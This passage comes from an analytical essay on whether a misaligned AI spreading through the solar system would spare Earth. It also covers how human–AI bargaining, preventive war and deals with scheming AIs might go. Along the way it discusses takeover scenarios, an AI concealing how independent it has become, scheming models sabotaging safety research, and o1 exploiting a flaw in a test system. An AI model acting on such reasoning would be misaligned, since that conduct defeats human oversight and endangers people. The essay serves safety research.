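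The size of the solar system therefore doesn't show that an AI would spare Earth, though an AI might still want people to live. If it did, it could keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### Whether the AI would ever have enough

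An AI with modest goals might stop growing long before it needed Earth's sunlight. But according to the online supplement, a mind with many goals will want more resources as long as any one of those goals is unsatisfied. A diver, for example, wants a limited amount of oxygen but may also want to go on improving the world forever. Even an AI whose only goal was to paint one car red could use more energy to check that the car was still red and to stop anyone from repainting it.

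Yudkowsky also expects AI companies to select against easily satisfied AIs. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. As an example of the persistence that companies reward, he cites o1, an OpenAI model that had to break into a piece of software as a security test. The software had failed to start, so o1 used a flaw in the test system to start it and make it output the answer.

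The o1 case is good evidence that training can make an AI persist within a task. But o1 stopped once it had the answer, so the case is weaker evidence that an AI would want all the energy the Sun produces. The selection argument is stronger because it requires only one ambitious AI among many modest ones.

An AI whose goals can be fully satisfied could still be dangerous, because it might need a whole solar system to satisfy them. It would begin on Earth, which the supplement calls "ground zero". If using up Earth were the simplest way to start, an AI that did not care about people would have no reason to choose a slower way.

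### Trading with someone who could take your land

People might try to buy their sunlight. This hope often rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
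|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both save time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both goods.

The calculation depends on the Sylvanians surviving and keeping their land. If Freedonia could seize the land and work it with machines, it could keep all 45 hot dogs instead of buying 15. Yudkowsky notes that horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but the work was not always worth the price of their hay. Similarly, people could keep Earth's sunlight through trade only if they used it to make something the AI valued more than whatever it could make with that sunlight itself. He thinks it would be rather odd if they could, and he is probably right about a superintelligence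 that can build its own workers.

But an AI would risk losses by seizing land from owners who can fight back. While it still depends on launches and spare parts from Earth, it may lose less by trading than by fighting. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore strongest against the hope that trade would protect people after the AI no longer needs them.

### What Earth's sunlight would cost

Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. To let that light through, an AI would need to leave a much larger share of its swarm open.

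Suppose the collectors cover a sphere at Mercury's average distance from the Sun, 58 million km. If the Sun were a point of light, a hole about 4,900 km across would be enough. The hole would have to circle the Sun once a year to stay in line with Earth. An AI that did not want to move it could leave open the whole ring that the hole sweeps out. The ring's share of the sphere is Earth's radius divided by its distance from the Sun:

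6,371 km / 149.6 million km ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵

or about 4 parts in 100,000. This is some 94,000 times the area of the moving hole.

Unfortunately, the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. Through a hole 4,900 km across, people on Earth would see only a speck of the Sun's disc and get about 0.003% of normal daylight. The light from the whole disc narrows towards Earth in a cone, and at Mercury's distance, which is 0.387 of Earth's, the cone's radius is

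696,000 × (1 − 0.387) + 6,371 × 0.387 ≈ 429,000 km

A hole of that size takes up about 1.4 parts in 100,000 of the sphere. The permanent ring takes up about 0.74%, more than 170 times what it would take up if the Sun were a point.

Collectors in ordinary orbits could not avoid the ring, because every orbit around the Sun either lies in the plane of Earth's orbit or crosses it twice per revolution. A collector could hover outside the ring on the pressure of sunlight, but only if it weighed no more than about 1.5 grams per square metre, compared with 3.92 kg per square metre for the Mercury design described earlier.

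Turning each collector edge-on whenever it passed between Earth and the Sun would be easier. If the collectors were spread evenly, each would lose about seven minutes of work a year. The AI could also block all the sunlight and light Earth with lamps. If a third of the collected sunlight became electricity and half of that became light, the lamps would use about 3 parts in a billion of the Sun's output, far less than would be lost through a gap.

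| What the AI would provide | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|
| 100 watts for each of eight billion people | 2 parts in 10¹⁵ |
| The amount of light that now reaches Earth | 4.5 parts in 10 billion |
| The same amount of light from lamps | about 3 parts in a billion |
| A gap that follows Earth | 1.4 parts in 100,000 |
| A permanently open ring | 0.74% |

On Yudkowsky's scale, the moving gap would cost Arnault about $2.3 million and the permanent ring about $1.3 billion. An AI that wanted to spare Earth would presumably look for a method that took less energy than the ring. Any method would need upkeep, because broken collectors cannot turn edge-on and lamps burn out. If the AI stopped caring about Earth after a thousand years, the planet would gradually lose its light.

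A partial swarm would dim the Sun roughly in proportion to the area it covered. On the schedule for taking Mercury apart, coverage would grow from 1% to 100% in under four years, so daylight would look almost normal until near the end.

Soares writes that living things would freeze once an AI had enclosed the Sun in a swarm of solar collectors. That would happen if the swarm directed its waste heat away from Earth. If it instead radiated the heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared. The planet would stay warm, but plants cannot grow on infrared, so nearly everything that depends on them would starve.

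### The cost of going slowly at the start

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industry on Earth are a more important concern than a Dyson swarm, and easier to imagine. In a comment under Soares's post, he argued that an AI aiming to grow as fast as possible would start from the factories already on Earth and keep building there after the heat had become deadly, killing many people as a side effect.

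To spare humans, the AI would have to slow down or move its industry into space sooner than it otherwise would. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly estimated in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. He thought the AI would lose well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach.

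Their estimates of the cost are easy to check. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so a probe that leaves today at almost the speed of light can only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Each year of delay takes about one light year off that radius. The volume within reach shrinks by

3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year

or about 1.5 parts in 100 billion per month. Christiano's range for the whole cost of sparing people was one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, and a month's delay falls inside it.

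The delay is much harder to estimate. Energy use could double as many as nine times between the first degree of warming and a surface temperature of 100 °C. If industry doubled every month, an AI that stopped at one degree of warming would give up at most nine months of growth on Earth. If industry doubled every year, the AI could give up nine years, although growth in space would make up for some of the loss. A one-month delay therefore looks optimistic unless industry grows very fast. But even with a nine-year delay, the AI would lose only about 1.6 parts in a billion of what it could reach.

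An impatient AI that valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.4% of the total value from a month's delay, hundreds of millions of times as much as a perfectly patient AI would lose. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI is less likely to try to take over and more likely to accept a deal from humans, since a takeover takes time.

Sparing Earth could set an AI back even more if it has competitors. Suppose two equally matched AIs each control an industry that doubles every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. A few days' delay would hardly matter to the AIs as a group, but it could decide which of them won. To spare Earth, they would have to agree to slow down together, or one would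 have to be so far ahead that it could wait without losing its lead.

### How little the AI would have to care

If the AI is patient and has no serious rivals, it would give up so little by sparing Earth that a very weak motive could be enough. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on wilderness, on animals they will never see and on gods that most other people do not believe in. He cannot think of a convincing account of AI psychology that would make it nearly certain that an AI wouldn't care even this much about its makers.

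Soares answers that making an AI care a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* also calls it unlikely that an AI would care about people even slightly. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them. An AI might "preserve" humanity the way people protecting a wilderness might redesign it so that the animals no longer suffered.

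The resources an AI would give up to spare Earth can be a tiny fraction of the total and still be enormous in absolute terms. An AI expanding at 99% of light speed could reach about 4.1 billion galaxies, so a month's delay would make it lose about 6% of a galaxy, or some six billion stars. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes made this objection to the step from "slight caring" to "a slight share of resources". An AI might care about people enough to prefer a living Earth to a dead one, but still let them die to gain one extra star.

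Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI sets aside a small share of what it has, however rich it becomes. He pointed out that people often care in this way. Even fairly strict utilitarians, who want to do as much good as possible, probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The commenter thought this described humans, and minds made of many competing parts, better than typical AIs trained by reward.

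The disagreement is mainly about how much we can infer about AI minds from human minds. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has studied, and most of them care at least a little about weaker creatures. AIs also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and their makers reward them for behaving kindly. This makes some concern for people plausible. But training can also reward a system for looking kind to the people who grade it, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would still care about people or would only have learned to appear to.

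Greenblatt gave an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that the motive would not be enough. Together these give about a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is enough. The numbers are guesses, and he became less optimistic after further thought. In a later comment, he gave only a 35% chance that AIs would value human survival for its own sake enough to use one part in ten billion of their resources on it.

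The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Soares says his post explains what a completely indifferent AI would do, and that he isn't highly confident people would get no future at all. He says they might live in an alien zoo or as minds running on a spare asteroid. Carl Shulman objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies, so even a small chance of survival should be stated clearly.

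Survival also covers a wide range of outcomes. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very weak motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. The software option might use a trillionth of the AI's resources, perhaps a thousandth of what preserving Earth would take. People in the shelter would be alive but would have lost the planet and any say in what happened to them.

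### Observers the AI cannot see

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them because it could not rule out meeting an alien civilisation, which might distrust it for having killed its makers. Sparing people would also keep its options open, since it could still kill them later but could not undo killing them. Aliens might also offer the AI something in exchange for keeping humanity alive, out of kindness or because they found humans interesting.

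This gives the AI a reason to keep something of humanity, though not necessarily living people on a living Earth. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that stored brain scans could be sold to a wider range of buyers than living people, because the AI could rebuild people or even the solar system to order. It might also take fewer resources to kill everyone and forge the evidence than to look after them for a hundred million years, and a distant civilisation would have trouble telling the difference.

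Matolcsi (2024) developed a related argument in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Suppose that some civilisations like ours succeed in making superintelligence safe and spread across the universe. They could run many realistic simulations of worlds where a misaligned AI has just taken over. If the AI in a simulation spared its humans, the civilisation running it would give that AI ten planets in the real universe. If it didn't, it would get at most a single server to run on.

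A new AI could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations. If the chance that it is in one is *p*, and sparing Earth costs one planet, it should spare Earth when

10*p* > 1 − *p*

which means when *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi asks the AI to bind itself before it becomes smart enough to work out whether its world is real. After that it could conquer the rest of the universe, but it would be unable to harm people on Earth.

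The calculation leaves out what the AI would lose through delay. If sparing people slowed it by a month, it would lose about six billion stars in the real world, and ten planets would not make up for that. An AI that valued every star equally and had even odds of being in a simulation would want a reward of about six billion stars. Each such reward would be only about one part in 70 billion of what a successful civilisation could reach. The simulators could therefore meet this objection by offering much larger rewards.

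In the same post, Matolcsi discusses a more basic objection from Soares, that humanity's success or failure may already be almost settled, so very few versions of our world end well. If success needed 75 more lucky coin tosses, only about one world in 4 × 10²² would succeed. The successful worlds could not buy even one star for each failed world, because only about 4 × 10²⁰ stars are in reach. Matolcsi answers that the count should start earlier, such as 200 years ago, when more outcomes were still open.

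Soares also doubts that successful civilisations would choose to use their resources this way. Matolcsi says he would, and that a few people like him could provide enough resources to do it. It is hard to know how much weight a real AI would give any of this. An argument that an AI would spare people is much less reliable if it depends on what the AI believes about other universes than if it depends on what the AI wants in this one.

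### What leaving for space would remove

The AI could kill people as a side effect of its industry, because it saw them as opponents, or because it wanted the material they live on. Space expansion changes each risk differently.

Moving to space does most to reduce side effects. An AI that moved its industry off Earth early would stop adding to the planet's heat, and its mines and factories would no longer compete with people for land and water. But it would have to move before the damage was done, which is when leaving would take the most resources. If it built a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, after its industry had doubled many more times, it would also have to avoid blocking Earth's sunlight.

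Distance would only partly reduce the threat that people pose to an AI. People would find it hard to attack factories in the asteroid belt, so an AI with a secure base there would have less reason to strike first. But people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and the new one could follow the first into space. Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to make all its infrastructure safe from whatever they built next. Shulman replied that several superintelligent police for every living person would use little energy compared with what a human body needs to stay alive. By that estimate, an AI could guard against a rival without killing anyone. But the guards would have to stay on Earth, so people there would still live under the AI's control.

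The danger from conflict is also greatest before the AI leaves. A weak AI might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or threaten to kill them to make them give in. The takeover would come before departure, and Greenblatt estimated that if industrial growth did not cause extinction, about a quarter of people would die in the takeover itself, on average across the possibilities.

The argument that an AI would spare Earth because it could get materials from space starts strong but gets weaker. Human bodies would supply little material, since all of them together weigh roughly half a billion tonnes, about a trillionth of Mercury's mass. Soares notes that an AI could burn the rest of the living world for energy. By a rough estimate, all the plants, animals and microbes on Earth hold about 2 × 10²² joules, equal to a day or two of the sunlight that reaches the planet. The Sun emits that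 much in total in about 50 microseconds. Burning forests might help an AI grow slightly faster in its first months, but an AI with even a small swarm of solar collectors would gain almost nothing from it.

If an AI wanted as much rock and metal as it could get, Earth would be one of the best places to find it. Earth weighs about as much as Mercury, Venus, Mars, the Moon and the asteroid belt combined, so it holds about half of the rocky material in the inner solar system. Most of the mass farther out is hydrogen and helium, and much of the rock there lies deep inside giant planets. The AI would probably start with asteroids and Mercury, because lifting material off Earth takes about seven times as much energy per kilogram as lifting it off Mercury. But with a complete swarm, it could pull Earth apart using about a week of the Sun's output, although getting rid of the heat would make the job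 take far longer.

Some dangers do not depend on a shortage of space. Christiano mentions that an AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or might dislike people. Greenblatt gave an 8% chance that an AI that had taken over would want to do something to people that killed many of them, and a 4% chance that this would cause extinction.

Across all the routes, he estimated that about half of the people alive would die after a takeover by misaligned AI, with a 25% chance of extinction. Redwood Research's version of his notes is subtitled "Large fractions of people will die, but literal human extinction seems unlikely". Industrial growth accounted for 15 of the 25 percentage points of extinction risk, and an early move into space could reduce that part most. But the AI would have to accept the delay, and by then people might have little left to offer it.

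## How expansion changes bargaining between humans and AI

Space expansion changes bargaining mainly by improving the AI's outside option, which is what it gets if it makes no deal. An AI in a data centre on Earth has a poor outside option, because without a deal its owner can switch it off. An AI that makes its own computers from asteroid rock can refuse any offer from Earth and keep running. The improvement is gradual, as the AI stops needing one human service after another.

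### What humans can offer or withhold

| What humans supply | Why an AI on Earth needs it | When an AI in space could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | People run the grids that feed data centres | Soon after launch, although new solar panels come from Earth until it can make its own |
| Launch | Only rockets can move machines off Earth | When local factories make everything it needs |
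| Repair | Technicians replace failed parts | When robots can do the work and have the parts |
| Chips | AI hardware fails and becomes outdated | When it has its own chip factory, probably last |
| Legal recognition | It could own property, sign contracts and go to court | When it no longer trades with people or companies |
| Permission to run | Owners and governments can shut it down | When its computers are out of their reach |

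Human sources of leverage over a space industry do not all shrink at the same rate as its closure, the share of its own parts that it makes, increases. If closure rises from 95% to 99%, launch companies lose four-fifths of their business per tonne of new machinery, but an embargo could still stop the industry from growing. Each tonne of imports withheld would also prevent five times as much growth as before.

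Higher closure also makes an embargo easier to survive, because the AI needs only a fifth as many stored parts for each tonne it adds. Human leverage could therefore stay strong until very late and then mostly disappear when the first local chip factory starts working.

Withholding chips is also much slower than withholding power. Cutting the electricity to a data centre stops it as soon as the backup generators run out of fuel. A chip embargo takes effect only as the AI's existing computers wear out, which could take years. The suppliers lose sales in the meantime, and the embargo fails if one country with rockets and chips keeps selling.

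People give up little by offering AI systems legal recognition. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that a stable legal status could encourage advanced AI systems to cooperate. Its argument allows for a pause button, because people can take an AI offline for a while without permanently harming it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) likewise uses due process and the balancing of rights to reconcile AI rights with safety. But a court on Earth could do little for or against an AI whose property was all in the asteroid belt.

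People could also promise not to build a rival superintelligence. Even an AI with full closure might value this promise highly, because it would still have to worry about rivals. But any well-funded laboratory could break the promise, and the AI might decide that disarming the laboratories was safer than trusting them.

### How a bargain divides the gains

The mathematician John Nash published a standard way to predict how two parties split the gains from a deal in 1950. Let *S* be the total they can produce together, and let *d*ₕ and *d*ₐ be the outside options of the humans and the AI. In the simplest version, each side gets its outside option plus half of whatever remains:

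humans: dₕ + (S − dₕ − dₐ) / 2

AI: dₐ + (S − dₕ − dₐ) / 2

The table compares an AI that still depends on Earth with one that has its own industry. The units are arbitrary.

| | AI depends on Earth | AI has its own industry |
|---|---|---|
| Total with a deal | 100 | 1,000 |
| Human outside option | 30 | 10 |
| AI's outside option | 10 | 900 |
| Remaining surplus | 60 | 90 |
| Humans get | 60 | 55 |
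| AI gets | 40 | 945 |
| Human share | 60% | 5.5% |

The human share collapses, yet the amount humans get barely changes. To see why, rewrite their payoff as

½ [dₕ + (S − dₐ)]

where *S* − *d*ₐ is what human cooperation adds to what the AI could get alone. Cooperation adds 90 in the first case and 100 in the second, while the human outside option falls from 30 to 10. Humans gain half of 10 and lose half of 20, so they end up 5 worse off.

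A larger total leaves humans better off if the value of their cooperation rises by more than their outside option falls. If the AI could get only 800 alone with its own industry, humans would receive 105, nearly twice what they had before. If it could get 990 alone, human cooperation would add no surplus to divide, and humans would get only their outside option of 10.

The equal split is an assumption. If the AI is more patient or better at negotiating, it might take 90% of the surplus, and humans would get 19 instead of 55. The AI might also threaten to make life on Earth worse, which would lower the human outside option before talks began.

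If 55 units are enough to feed and house everyone, people might not mind that the AI has 17 times as much. But the AI can use those resources to strengthen its position before the next negotiation. Nash's formula assumes that both sides keep the deal, and a party whose strength is growing quickly may soon want to renegotiate.

### Why a coming shift can cause a fight now

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states sometimes fight anyway. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot bind itself now. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war, in which power shifts too far and too fast for any believable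 promise to make up for the shift.

Suppose humans and an AI share resources worth 1 in every period, and the winner of a war takes all of them from then on. Humans would win with probability *p* today and *p*′ from the next period onward. War costs each side *c* per period, and the discount factor δ measures how much a payoff in the next period counts compared with one now. Averaged over time, humans do better by fighting now if

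p − c > (1 − δ) + δ(p′ + c)

The left side is what humans expect from war, and the right side is the best peace they can hope for. The AI can give them everything in the current period, which has a weight of 1 − δ. After that, the AI is stronger and would concede at most *p*′ + *c* to avoid a war.

Take *p* = 0.7, *c* = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, so that war is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

- If *p*′ = 0.1, the best peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and humans fight.
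- If *p*′ = 0.5, the best peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and humans keep the peace.

The switch comes at a *p*′ of about 0.46. Humans can tolerate some decline in their chance of winning, but they will not wait for it to fall from 70% to 10%.

Even this calculation overstates the value of peace, because it assumes that humans set the terms after they have become weaker. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes the demands and leaves the declining side only what it could get by fighting, which is *p*′ − *c*. With *p*′ = 0.5, peace is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and humans fight after all. They would keep the peace only if their chance of winning stayed above about 66%.

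This kind of war can start without hatred or misunderstanding. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Here, humans could attack by shutting down data centres, seizing chips or destroying a launch site. An AI that saw this coming might strike first or conceal how close it was to independence.

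An AI that is growing stronger generally has good reason to behave well. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that in Fearon's and Powell's models, rising states should avoid war because peace lets them keep growing. It also notes that Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while weak and rising, so real states don't always wait. Years of good conduct by an AI that still needed Earth would be weak evidence of how it would act once it no longer did, because both a loyal AI and a patient disloyal one would behave well until then.

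Powell describes a model by Fearon in which territory makes its owner stronger, so each concession weakens the side that makes it. If power changes smoothly, the two sides never fight, because the stronger side keeps each new demand small enough that the other prefers to accept it. Humans could lose nearly everything to AI through a slow shift like this, without resistance ever being worth it.

Sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake and both sides are very patient, Powell's version of the model predicts war when a concession would raise the rising side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Moving from 94% to 95% closure probably would not raise it that much. A first working chip factory might, if it ended the AI's last dependence on Earth. The most dangerous moment could therefore come just before the factory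 opens, when humans still have leverage and can see that they are about to lose it.

Fearon mentions that the rising side could give away some of its new strength so that nobody needs to attack it. European powers sometimes let a rival take territory to offset their own gains. An AI could agree to leave all chip production on Earth, accepting slower growth in exchange for safety. It would have to make the arrangement hard to reverse, since a superintelligence that had designed a chip factory once could presumably do so again.

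### Whether AI and humanity would go to war

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies this theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers AIs that are roughly as powerful as humans and have goals that conflict with ours. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the prize, each expects to get 40% by fighting. Both would prefer any split that gives each side between 40% and 60%. He argues that humans and AIs would be unusually likely to fail to agree on such a split.

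AI abilities could improve quickly and in jumps, especially if AIs help to build better AIs. Some possible bargains would themselves shift power, since accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI and gaining the right to improve itself would strengthen it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve would shift some power to the AI. Permission to build in space raises the same problem, because every new factory would improve the AI's position in the next negotiation.

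The two sides might also disagree about who would win. Suppose humans think they have a 70% chance of winning, while the AI gives itself 60%. If war would destroy 20% of the prize, humans will insist on at least 56% of it and the AI on at least 48%. These add up to 104%, so no split satisfies both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure, neither side has fought this kind of war before, and both have reasons to bluff.

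Distance would make it harder to estimate how much an AI's industry still depends on outside supplies. Inspectors would struggle to assess a base in the asteroid belt, and the AI would have reasons to mislead them in either direction. It could exaggerate its independence to get better terms or understate it to avoid a preventive attack.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human armies have sometimes spared cities and civilians because the enemy could retaliate in kind, and they have stopped at rivers and coastlines because both sides could recognise the line. An AI may have no civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities. In his numerical example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by showing restraint only if it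 thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show it too.

He therefore suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to defend and respect. Space would give them a clearer border than any on Earth and would keep the AIs' machines away from people. Distance also tends to make peace more stable, because an army gets weaker the farther it has to travel. So moving AI off Earth could make a war less likely to begin or spread once the move is complete, but the move itself creates the kind of power shift that starts wars.

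Goldstein's other proposals include better measurement of AI abilities, more trade, votes for AIs and a cap on how fast AI improves. The cap addresses preventive war most directly, but the two sides would also be likely to fight over it. Goldstein acknowledges that his model does not apply to systems vastly stronger than people, because such systems would have no need to bargain with them. The model therefore fits an AI that still needs deliveries from Earth much better than one that has dismantled Mercury.

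### Whether legal rights would help

A more specific proposal is to let AIs own things. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that existing law makes conflict between humans and AI more likely. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston. According to *AI Rights for Human Safety*, humans and AIs are likely to be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma under present law, meaning that each does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Some invented payoffs show the structure, with the human payoff first:

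| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the basic private rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both. If trade raises each side's payoff from peace from 3 to 6, while attacking a peaceful partner still yields 5, neither side wants to attack as long as it expects the other to keep the peace.

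An earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety* adds that a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would have little effect, presumably because it gives an AI nothing to lose by attacking. Salib argued for property rights in an interview with the news site Transformer (*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*), saying that an AI with no cooperative way to pursue its goals has only uncooperative ones left.

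The proposal depends on trade remaining valuable, because trade can keep the peace only by making each side worth more to the other alive than dead. Fearon's article describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated meetings don't help them, because the one who is killed cannot retaliate. Repeated trade between humans and AI has the same problem if the first attack could be decisive.

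An AI that depended less on humans would gain less from trading with them. If trade added only 1 to its payoff from peace, the AI would get 4 from peace and 5 from attacking, so it would again do better by attacking. Property rights could speed up its move to independence, because they would let it buy rockets, solar panels and chip-making machines. A law could forbid those purchases, but the AI would then have less reason to value its rights.

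*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AIs should own the computers they run on and their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One reason it gives for a superintelligence to stay loyal once it had these rights is that AIs would need the agreement for protection against each other. This is plausible if there are many AIs of similar strength. But AIs could also agree to protect each other and leave humans out, so humans would need some role in the agreement that the AIs could not easily fill themselves.

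### Giving AI space and keeping Earth

Because the solar system is so large, an obvious division would be to give the AI nearly everything beyond Earth and let people keep the planet. Neither side would ordinarily miss much, since Earth receives almost none of the Sun's light and most people never expected to leave it.

People don't occupy the asteroids, so they would give up little by offering them to an AI. The valuable parts of the offer are launches, chips and a promise not to interfere while the AI gets established. The offer is therefore worth most before the AI reaches full closure, and may be worth almost nothing afterwards.

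Whether an AI would accept a deal also depends on how much it values additional resources. An AI whose goals are linear in resources values twice as many galaxies twice as much, while one whose goals have diminishing returns values each extra galaxy less than the one before. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives several examples of AIs that might be fairly easy to satisfy, including one that cares about its own well-being, one that cares about a near-term cause such as animal welfare, and one that wants paperclips but doesn't care much how many.

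Suppose an AI has a chance *q* of seizing everything by force and gets nothing if it fails. Humans offer it a share *s* of all resources, and it thinks they will keep their word with probability *r*. It should accept if

r × u(s) > q

where *u*(*s*) is how good a share *s* is compared with having everything. For linear goals *u*(*s*) = *s*, and the square root of *s* is a simple example of diminishing returns. With *r* = 0.8, the AI needs at least these shares:

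| AI's chance of seizing everything | Linear goals | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25% | 0.016% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 39% |
| 90% | No share is enough | No share is enough |

Diminishing returns greatly reduce the share an AI would accept when it is weak, but much less when it is strong. An AI that was almost satisfied with a single star would accept far smaller shares than those in the table. But neither kind of AI accepts an offer if it thinks humans are less likely to keep their word than it is to win, so the last row has no solution. Larger offers cannot fix this, and Redwood Research notes that implausibly large ones might make humans even less credible.

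Humans may still be able to bargain with an AI whose goals are linear in resources, because humans may have diminishing returns themselves. Someone who cares mostly about family, health and a living Earth loses little by giving away 99% of the universe. If the AI is 80% confident that humans would honor that offer, it should accept if its chance of winning by force is below about 79%. The deal would bind people not yet born, some of whom might have wanted those stars. It would also leave Earth surrounded by the industry of a misaligned AI, so the deal's value to humans depends on whether the AI would keep its side.

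### Why a weaker AI might accept sooner

Redwood Research focuses on AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have roughly a 1% chance or less of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI should expect a more capable model to replace it soon. It could help a successor take over, but this would benefit it only if the successor shared its goals or chose to repay it. It might try to train the successor to share its goals, but its own makers failed to do the same with it, and it would have to succeed in secret. Humans have an advantage over a future AI as trading partners because they already exist and can agree on terms in advance.

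In exchange for payment, the AI might reveal how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws it has noticed. The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The foundation would invest most of it until people developed better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its promises. One suggested use for the money is to launch self-replicating space probes, so an early AI could acquire a stake in space without building anything there now.

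Even an AI with linear goals might take such a deal, because its help could be worth much more to humans than its small chance of taking over is worth to it. Suppose its help raises the chance that humans keep control from 80% to 90%. Humans who valued resources linearly could then give up almost 11% of the future and still expect to gain. Suppose also that the AI has a 1% chance of seizing everything and sees an 80% chance that humans would honor the deal if they kept control. Allowing for the 10% chance that humans lose control and cannot honor it, the AI needs a share of only about 1.4%. Any share between about 1.4% and 11% therefore benefits both sides.

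The AI would also have a reason to keep its promise, since it gets paid only if humans stay in control. But a long wait may weaken that reason. An AI that values a payment 5% less for each year of delay would value one due in 20 years at about 36% of its full amount. Paying part of the money early, after the AI has done something people can check, would help and also build trust.

Transformer's article raises several doubts about making deals with AIs. Nobody knows what AIs want, if they want anything, or whether a deal made with a model in one conversation binds it in another. Companies also constantly deceive AIs in tests, so an AI may reasonably suspect that an offer is another test. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that developers have an especially strong incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment. One proposed remedy is for companies to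 label real offers as honest and never misuse the label, though this would restrict the tests they could run.

If a company pays for evidence of past scheming, it could also encourage an AI to scheme so that it has evidence to sell. Salib adds that an AI that admits to being misaligned may lose any chance to pursue its goals, because its makers may modify it or refuse to release it. A good offer would have to compensate it for that loss.

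One small experiment suggests that an AI may respond to an offer. Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works at the AI company Anthropic, gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, sometimes offering to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. According to Transformer, Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the money. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish. The experiment doesn't show whether an AI would give up a real chance of escape or takeover in return for a promise.

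Such deals may also be useful only for a short period. The AI must be capable enough to understand an agreement and keep it across many conversations, but too weak to expect to gain much by breaking it. If AI progress is fast, that period might last only months, and setting up a trustworthy foundation could take longer.

### Who could enforce the deal

An AI that makes a deal with humans early on runs the risk that they will not deliver what they promised. Once it has full closure in space, meaning it can make everything it needs without supplies from Earth, the risk shifts to humans, because the AI could take Earth despite the deal. Courts and armies on Earth could then do little to stop it, so anything that enforces the deal must be in place earlier.

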